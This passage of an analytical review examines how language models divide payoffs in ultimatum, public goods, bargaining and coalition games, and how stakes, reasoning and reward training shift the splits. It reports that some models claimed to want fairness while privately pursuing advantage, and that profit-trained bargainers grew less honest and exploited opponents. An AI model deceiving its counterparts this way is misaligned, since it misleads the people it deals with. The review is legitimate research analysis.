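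The trends among the cheaper models don't have this problem. OpenAI's figure fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Human writing alone seems unlikely to explain why two companies' models moved in opposite directions within a few generations. Post-training is the obvious explanation, and Affonso favours it, but all 25 models had been through it, and the companies also changed their training text and model sizes. He acknowledges that his data can't identify the cause.

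Until someone tests what share the most cooperative models demand, a high cooperation rate is a poor guide to how a model would divide a prize in a coalition game. Affonso says that the two are unrelated, because models demanded between 32 and 51 per cent from one another whatever their cooperation rate. Those figures come from games between the cheaper models, so they leave out the four Claude models that cooperated most.

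### Partisans in the Flemish coalition talks

*Digital Pantheon* set out to simulate the coalition talks that followed the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. It argues that post-training on human preferences makes models too neutral and agreeable to bargain like real partisans. Qian and colleagues' trading models readily accepted one another's concessions, which would fit that description.

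They addressed this by training copies of Google's Gemma 3 on the parties' manifestos. Each copy first learned to speak as its party, then to prefer its party's answers to ones that were non-committal or from an opposing ideology. After training, the models for three parties (N-VA, CD&V and Open Vld) negotiated 22 policy areas. The N-VA model also acted as formateur, leading the talks and drafting the agreement.

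The researchers take the claim about agreeableness mostly from earlier work, and their own evidence is an informal early test. They gave the formateur each party's Banzhaf index, which, like the Shapley value, measures how often a party is pivotal. A formateur without party training still favoured the moderate parties, while the party-trained one appeared to take the differences in power into account. They report no figures for this test and leave a proper comparison of trained and untrained agents to future work. The party-trained formateur had also learned from the manifesto of the largest party, N-VA, so it may have been favouring that party rather than responding to bargaining power.

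The second training stage is a form of preference training, which the researchers used to make the agents more partisan. So if the method worked as they describe, the effect of preference training on how hard a model bargains depends on which answers the trainers prefer.

N-VA had 40 per cent of the influence on the final text, CD&V 32 and Open Vld 28, compared with 50, 27 and 23 per cent of the coalition's seats. All three parties were pivotal, because no two of them had a majority in the 124-seat parliament, which would suggest an equal split. The result lies between that and a split by seats. But it is hard to interpret, because the influence scores count policy clauses, with more points for those that survived intact, and the clauses don't add up to a fixed prize.

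### Games that models have read about

Memorization can also confound comparisons of base and post-trained models. Many textbooks and papers describe the ultimatum game and the prisoner's dilemma, including both the selfish solution and how people actually play. A base model that offers 40 out of 100 may be repeating a published average. In a sense that offer also comes from human text, but there is no reason to expect knowledge of an experiment's results to guide the model in an unfamiliar game.

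Bin Tareaf tested for this with an altered ultimatum game in which a refusal pays 40 points instead of nothing, so a player who wants points should refuse anything lower. He showed 12 models a fixed set of offers from 10 to 50 points. Only a version of DeepSeek's R1, the one model trained for reasoning, refused the offers below 40 and accepted those above it. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both the ordinary and the altered game, including 10 points when refusing would have paid 40.

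Qwen3-32B refused offers of 30 or less and accepted 33 and 37, which earned it 7 and 3 points fewer than refusing would have. Bin Tareaf attributes this to a memorised human threshold, since people often refuse less than about a third. That may be right, but the same model showed no threshold in the ordinary game, where a memorised habit should have been easiest to see. It might instead have responded to the points available for refusing in this version, but miscalculated their value.

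Familiar words can influence models as much as familiar payoffs. The three larger models that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma when they had to answer without reasoning. When they renamed the actions "Circle" and "Square" but kept the same incentives, cooperation fell to between 36 and 52 per cent, and the late surge inside the smaller model they examined disappeared. The push towards cooperation that they traced to the base model may therefore be little more than an association with the word "cooperate". That association can't fully explain cooperation in newer models, because Claude still cooperated most of the time when Affonso labelled the actions with neutral letters.

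Bin Tareaf also found a difference between first rounds and later ones. In a game where four players contribute to a common pool, eight of 11 models matched people's average contribution in the first round, but none matched it in the tenth. People contribute less as the game goes on, while seven of the models contributed more. A model can learn how such a game usually starts without acquiring the habits that shape people's later choices.

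### A test with base models

None of this evidence comes from base models dividing a coalition's payoff, but existing methods could test this. A base model can continue a transcript even though it doesn't reliably follow instructions. An experimenter could write the transcript of a 2-1-1-1 game, stop just before the number that the large player offers a small one, and measure the probability the model assigns to each possible number. Repeating this with the versions of Olmo 3 from each stage of training would show when equal splits become common.

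Changing the weights would make a memorised answer less useful. With weights of 4, 3, 3 and 3 and a quota of 7, the winning coalitions are the same as before, so a split in proportion to the Shapley values is still 75/25. A split in proportion to the weights changes from 67/33 to 57/43, and an equal split is still 50/50.

The experimenter would need to choose the wording of the transcript as carefully as the weights. A base model continues whatever kind of document it seems to be reading, so the large player will probably offer less in a game-theory exercise than in a story about four friends. The experimenter would have to try several kinds of transcript, and might find that the base model has no single way of splitting payoffs for post-training to preserve or replace.

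## What higher payoffs, instructions and reward training do to fair splitting

A habit of splitting equally is much less useful if it disappears when selfish play pays more. Payoff pressure means anything that makes selfish play more rewarding or more strongly demanded. Researchers have raised the sums at stake, had models reason for longer, changed their instructions and trained them on their own earnings. Most of this work uses two-player games. Two of the studies below use groups, but the players in them don't decide how to share a prize.

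### Larger sums in the ultimatum game

The BFI paper, by the economists Douglas Araujo and Harald Uhlig, tested six models in the two-player ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both sides with nothing. The sum to split was $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was a person or another AI.

Araujo and Uhlig conclude that models generally move closer to the selfish solution as the stakes rise. Averaged over all the set-ups, four of the six did, with offers falling by 5 to 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the sum. GPT-5 mini offered about 7 per cent whatever the sum, and Gemma 3's offers rose. But these averages combine very different trends. The paper's most detailed regression implies the following changes in the offer, in percentage points, for each tenfold increase:

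| Model | For itself, against an AI | For itself, against a person | Advising a person, against an AI | Advising a person, against a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | −16 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −15 | +6 | +29 | +3 |
| GPT-5 mini | −1 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −12 | +1 | −50 | −15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +5 | −27 | −3 | +11 |
| Mistral 7B | −3 | −7 | −5 | −5 |

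When DeepSeek played for itself against another AI, it offered about 54 per cent of $10 but only about 6 per cent of $10,000. Against a person, it offered about half at every amount. Gemma's offers to another AI fell in much the same way as the amount grew when it played for itself. But when it advised a person who faced an AI, its suggested offer rose from almost nothing to more than 80 per cent. It's hard to think of a fairness norm or a selfish strategy that would produce both trends.

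Some models offered more than half, with Llama 3.2 averaging 68 per cent and Mistral 62 per cent. Their stated reasons were mostly about avoiding a refusal, and the revised abstract of the BFI paper attributes these "altruistic" offers to that risk. Mistral once advised a person to keep only $1 of $10 so that an AI partner would accept. This is bad advice, since the partner would very probably have accepted $5. The stated reasons may not have produced the offers, but if they did, the offers came from excessive caution rather than kindness.

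In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) gave ten models the instructions from an earlier experiment in north-east India. The participants in that experiment divided sums ranging from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth about 1,600 hours of local wages, and offered a smaller share as the sum grew. Polachek and colleagues added a sum of 200,000 rupees for the models.

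Only Gemini 1.5 Pro's offers declined steadily across all five amounts, and they averaged 2 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for people. But a steady decline is a strict test, and when Polachek and colleagues fitted a single trend to each model's offers, most trends were negative, though weaker than the human one.

The instructions also included an argument for selfishness, which was that a partner who wants money should accept any positive offer, so the proposer should offer as little as possible. The Indian experiment had used this wording to get low offers. GPT-5.1 still offered 45 per cent on average, while DeepSeek-R1 offered 4 per cent. Since the prompt also told the models to respond as if they were human, GPT-5.1 may have been imitating what a person would do.

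In another version, the partner could not refuse the offer. A proposer who is generous only to avoid refusal should give less here, and five of the models did. The other five gave more, the opposite of what people usually do, so the risk of refusal can't fully explain their offers in the ultimatum game.

Neither study paid the models, so $10,000 was only a larger number in the prompt. The experiments test whether a model's answer depends on the size of the sum, which is much weaker than testing whether it would give up a real reward to be fair.

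### Longer reasoning

Extra reasoning gives a model more opportunity to notice that selfish play earns more, even though the payoffs stay the same. Li and Shirado (2025) tested this in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* with a public goods game for groups of four. Each player has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a common pot. The pot doubles and the players share it equally. A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 back from that contribution, so keeping the points always earns the individual more. But everyone ends up with 200 if all four contribute, and with 100 if nobody does.

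Li and Shirado compared four models with counterparts that reason at length before answering. They also used the two-player dictator game, with 100 points to divide. Each model played each game 100 times:

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Contributions to the pot, out of 100 | Average gift in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96 → 20 | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100 → 2 | 47% → 30% |
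| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23 → 0 | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 99 → 93 | 41% → 32% |

In most of these pairs, the two models also had different training, which could explain part of the gap. Only Claude is the same model with a setting switched on, and it has the smallest drop in contributions. But Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o itself reason in steps, and its contribution rate fell from 96 per cent to 33 per cent with 15 steps. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again lowered the rate by 58 per cent. (That request could be read as a hint that the first answer was wrong.)

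A model can cooperate less and still usually split equally. Although o1 contributed to the pot only a fifth of the time, it gave nothing in just 16 of 100 dictator game trials. The average and spread of its gifts are what one would expect if it gave exactly half in the other 84, so reasoning apparently didn't lead it to choose a somewhat smaller share.

Reasoning did not always make models more willing to accept unfair offers. In the ultimatum game, o1 would accept slightly less than GPT-4o, but the lowest offer DeepSeek-R1 would accept averaged 22 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.

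Li and Shirado also had groups of GPT-4o and o1 play the public goods game for ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points, and groups of only o1 earned 740. These totals seem to count only the gain over keeping everything, which could be at most 4,000. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it benefited from contributions it did not match. Over the rounds, GPT-4o contributed less and o1 somewhat more. In groups with two of each model, the contribution rate started at about 58 per cent and settled below 50 per cent.

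This is the strongest evidence here from groups, but the rules always divided the pot equally. Players chose whether to add to it and could not exclude anyone or bargain over shares. The models are also several generations old.

A newer study, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), measured how reasoning affects a division, though only between two players. It varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5.2 while copies of the model bargained as buyer and seller. More reasoning led to faster agreements but did not detectably change the buyer's share. So the drop in contributions to a common pot may not carry over to bargaining, where even a selfish player has to offer terms the other side will accept.

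### Instructions about patience

Liang and Xu's main experiment varied how much each player loses by waiting. A buyer and a seller negotiate how many units of a product to trade and the total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. The two take turns making offers for up to ten rounds and get nothing if they fail to agree.

The prompt gives both players' patience as numbers between 0 and 1. After each round of delay, the software multiplies a player's profit by that player's patience number. A deal worth 100 now is therefore worth 90 after one more round to a player with patience 0.9, and 40 to a player with patience 0.4. An impatient player has more to lose by refusing an offer, so a selfish opponent can demand more.

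Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played copies of themselves in 2,160 negotiations. Liang and Xu compared the results with a theoretical solution for selfish players:

| Patience of buyer / seller | Buyer's share in theory | Buyer's share with language models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 / 0.9 | about 13% | 40% |
| 0.9 / 0.4 | about 91% | 71% |

Patience shifted the models' splits in the direction theory predicts, so they weren't simply dividing everything in half. But the buyer's share changed by only about 31 percentage points, compared with 78 in theory. Liang and Xu describe this as a pull towards equal division, and it appeared in all nine models.

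It could come from a fairness norm, but we would also expect it from players who understand that patience helps and cannot work out how much. People in Agranov and colleagues' experiments likewise made more equal offers when bargaining power was hard to calculate. The models showed some signs of using rules of thumb. For example, sellers who made the first offer typically proposed about the average of the high and low quantities instead of designing an offer that would reveal the buyer's demand.

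Liang and Xu call patience the strongest single driver of how the two sides divide the profit and say that it accounts for 90 per cent of the explained variance. Across the 1,998 deals they analysed, four features of the experiment (patience, the level of demand, who proposed first, and how advanced the model was) together explained only 15.4 per cent of the variation in the buyer's share. Patience accounted for 13.8 of those 15.4 percentage points.

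The four features also leave out which company made the model, which mattered a great deal. When each model played a copy of itself, the buyer's share was 38 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 91 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a gap larger than the effect of patience in the table above. Patience had the strongest effect of the four features Liang and Xu compared, but not clearly a stronger one than the choice of model.

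A patience number changes the payoffs without telling the model to be greedy, so a selfish player should respond to it, whereas one committed to equal shares could ignore it. Telling a model whose side it is on can have an even larger effect. In the BFI study, Llama 3.3 offered another AI more than 90 per cent of $10 when playing for itself, but only about 20 per cent when advising a person.

Models' statements about fairness are also a poor guide to their aims. Liang and Xu used a language model to classify negotiators' messages and private reasoning, and found that negotiators sometimes appealed to fairness in their messages while privately reasoning about their own advantage.

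### Training a bargainer on its own profit

Lewis and colleagues (2017) trained agents against each other to bargain in ordinary language over a set of items. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) later used this approach with language models.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives a detailed before-and-after comparison for two players, a buyer and a seller who bargain over cheap goods such as rice. If the buyer can pay up to $2 and the seller can accept as little as $1, they have a surplus of $1 to share, and a price of $1.50 splits it equally. In each round, both name a price and send a message at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices.

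Five untrained models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, split the surplus almost evenly when both sides knew both limits, with the buyer getting between 50 and 56 per cent. When only one side knew both limits, the less informed side got 58 to 70 per cent, although in theory the better-informed side should get the larger share.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning. The model made 16 attempts at each negotiation, and training reinforced the attempts that earned it the largest share of the surplus. An attempt that ended without a deal earned nothing. The reward included no term for honesty or fairness.

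In some runs, the experimenters trained only the buyer or only the seller and left its opponent unchanged. In others, one model learned both roles by playing itself. They repeated the training with two reinforcement-learning methods, and each cell below gives one figure per method for how far the average price moved, as a percentage of the surplus. Negative figures favour the buyer and positive figures favour the seller.

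| Training | Both sides know both limits | Each side knows only its own limit |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer only | −31 / −29 | −21 / −12 |
| Seller only | +37 / +48 | +48 / +49 |
| Both roles, against itself | +7 / +6 | +15 / +23 |

The changes in the first two rows are very large. An increase of 48 per cent of the $1 surplus would raise the price of rice from $1.50 to $1.98, leaving the buyer with almost none of the surplus. Nobody had told the model to bargain harder, so its reward alone changed the split.

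In the last row, where both sides had learned and both limits were known, the price moved by only 6 to 7 per cent of the surplus. Much of the effect in the other rows therefore probably came from learning to exploit an opponent that could not adapt. In one condition, the average price after seller training was slightly above the buyer's limit, so the typical buyer lost money by agreeing. Such a buyer is failing to check the price, and a seller can exploit that however fairly it split the surplus before training.

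The trained and untrained versions played the same scenarios with the same price limits, about 320 times in each information condition, so differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain the price changes.

GPT-5.2 also rated each side's honesty from 0 to 4. The trained buyer's rating fell by about 0.35 in its main training condition, and the trained seller's fell by 0.44 or 0.72, depending on the method. In the buyer experiments, the untrained seller's ratings changed by no more than 0.12, so most of the drop seems to come from the training.

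Training changed the model's offers but hardly changed its language. In one example, the trained seller still said it wanted a fair price that would benefit both parties, while asking $7.00 for salt that the buyer could buy elsewhere for $6.17.

The trained sellers also overreached, closing 13 or 28 percentage points fewer deals than the untrained model when the buyer didn't know the seller's limit. Models trained against themselves also lost some deals. This experiment is good evidence that training on profit can undo near-equal splits between two players, at least for one small model with its reasoning switched off. It doesn't show what would happen if the opponent could buy from someone else.

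### Switching sides in groups of eight

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a coalition game. In its group bargaining test, eight agents are split into two camps, one that wants to raise a number and one that wants to lower it. In one scenario, bar owners and residents negotiate a city's night-time noise limit. In each of six rounds, every agent proposes a new limit and scores everyone else's proposal. The limit then moves by a weighted average of the proposed changes, with higher-scoring proposals counting more.

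Han and colleagues count a violation when an agent fails to propose a change in its own camp's direction. Violations were most common when the camps were very unequal in size, such as one against seven. GPT-4.1 mini and an untrained version of the small Qwen3-4B model committed them more often as the rounds went on.

Han and colleagues interpret this as experience overriding the agents' assigned roles. The scoring rule may explain why. After each round, an agent's score is the actual change in the limit divided by the change it had proposed, capped at 1 and −1. Suppose the limit is 60 decibels, seven residents propose 50, and one bar owner proposes 70. If all proposals have equal weight, the limit falls by 7.5 and the bar owner scores −0.75. If the bar owner had proposed 55 instead, the limit would have fallen by about 9.4 and its score would have been 1.

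Agents were prompted to maximise their reward, so an outnumbered agent had a good reason to join the majority. This payoff pressure affects whom an agent supports. But the agents had no prize to divide, so the test cannot show how it affects equal shares.

The reward training in this study also differs from that of Miceli-Barone and colleagues. Han and colleagues used 655 pairs of loyal and disloyal answers to train a version of Qwen to stay loyal to its camp, rather than to earn more. The agents' later drift came only from the results they saw in their prompts. The loyal version had few violations throughout the six rounds, which gives little support to the paper's broader claim that such training erodes quickly.

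The same study includes a game in which eight agents each decide whether to invest in a shared pool. If enough of them invest, all eight agents' capital grows by 20 per cent, whether or not they invested. Otherwise the investors lose 20 per cent and the others lose nothing. An agent gains by investing only if exactly one more investor is needed.

Han and colleagues call investing "collusion" and trained agents to avoid it, although it harms nobody in this game. When the group needed four investors, training lowered the investment rate from 77 per cent to 57 or 36 per cent, depending on the method. Over three rounds, investment rose again when two or four investors were enough, and fell when the group needed six or eight. The agents seem to have learned from whether earlier investments succeeded. Everyone's capital grows at the same rate after a success, so agents don't bargain over shares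 in this game either.

### Shifting norms in people and models

A sharing norm that changes with the prompt may not reflect a stable preference. If Llama 3.3 offers 90 per cent in one role and 20 per cent in another, its offers may just depend on which kind of text the prompt resembles.

But people's behaviour changes with context too. The Indian participants offered a smaller share when the sum was large. The Caltech students offered equal splits far more often in a three-round bargaining game than in a one-round version. Few would conclude from this that the students lacked a sense of fairness.

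I think this reply succeeds for some of the evidence but not all of it.

People mostly change their offers when something affects what the offer costs them or what a partner will accept. The models' response to patience fits this pattern, because an impatient player has more to lose by refusing. Other changes in the models' offers have no such reason. As the stakes rose, Gemma's offers fell in one role and rose steeply in another, and five models in the study by Polachek and colleagues gave more when the partner could not refuse. Nine of the ten also offered less when the prompt mentioned existing savings of 493 rupees, while earlier earnings made no significant difference to what the people in India offered.

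If a model is told to maximise its side's payoff, a selfish split is weak evidence of how it would share without that instruction, because it has been given a job to do. Similarly, a lawyer who wins a lopsided settlement for a client may still split a restaurant bill equally. This caution applies to the representatives in Ali's three-party votes and to So Long Sucker, where the rules allow only one winner.

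Reward training changes the model itself, so a model that doesn't split payoffs equally after training may still have tended to do so before. Post-training may change a base model's habits in the same way.

A better way to identify a preference is to measure how much a model will give up for it. An experimenter could let a model choose between an equal split and a larger share for itself, and gradually increase the difference. The model has something that works like a preference if it switches at about the same point across many wordings and roles, but probably doesn't if that point changes with irrelevant details.

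### Adding a third player

Results from two-player games could understate or overstate the effect of payoff pressure in a coalition game. A third player gives the other two someone to exclude, but can also compete by offering better terms.

The rice example shows how much a rival can matter. The original buyer will pay up to $2 and the original seller will accept $1:

| Players | Price if nobody can profitably switch partners | Seller's share of the $1 surplus |
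|---|---|---|
| One buyer and one seller | Anything from $1.00 to $2.00 | 0 to 100% |
| A second buyer who will pay up to $1.90 | $1.90 to $2.00 | 90 to 100% |
| A second seller who will accept $1.10 | $1.00 to $1.10 | 0 to 10% |

When there are two players, agreeing on $1.50 can have many explanations because it is an obvious compromise. If a second buyer joins, the seller can get $1.90, so a seller who understands this and still accepts $1.50 gives up at least 40 cents. That choice would be much stronger evidence of a norm. A model trained to bargain hard might also do very well against a buyer who has no other seller to turn to, but very badly once that buyer has one.

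Competition to join a coalition can also produce equal splits without any concern for fairness. Suppose three players are equally strong and any two can win 100 units. A player trained to demand 70 may be left out when the other two form a coalition and take 50 each. After enough losses, a selfish learner could settle on asking for half. In that case, results from two-player training would underestimate how equally coalition members share.

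In a two-player game, greed can affect only the shares or whether the players agree. In a three-player game, a proposer can split equally with one partner and keep more money by leaving the other player with nothing, as people usually did in Funaki and colleagues' experiment. If higher stakes or reward training made models exclude players more often, a study that recorded only the split within the winning coalition would not detect the change.

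The voting rule also matters because, as in Ali's games, careful reasoning can make a selfish proposer more generous under unanimity and less generous under majority rule.

An experimenter could separate these effects by having a model play the 2-1-1-1 game before and after training it with its own payoff as the reward. The experimenter would record every offer, each coalition's members and their payoffs. If the large player's offers to a small partner fell from 50 towards 25, the training would have weakened equal splitting. If the offers stayed at 50 but coalitions of all four became rarer, the training would have changed whom the model includes. If the three small players learned to unite against a greedy large one, the training could leave the large player worse off than when it offered half.
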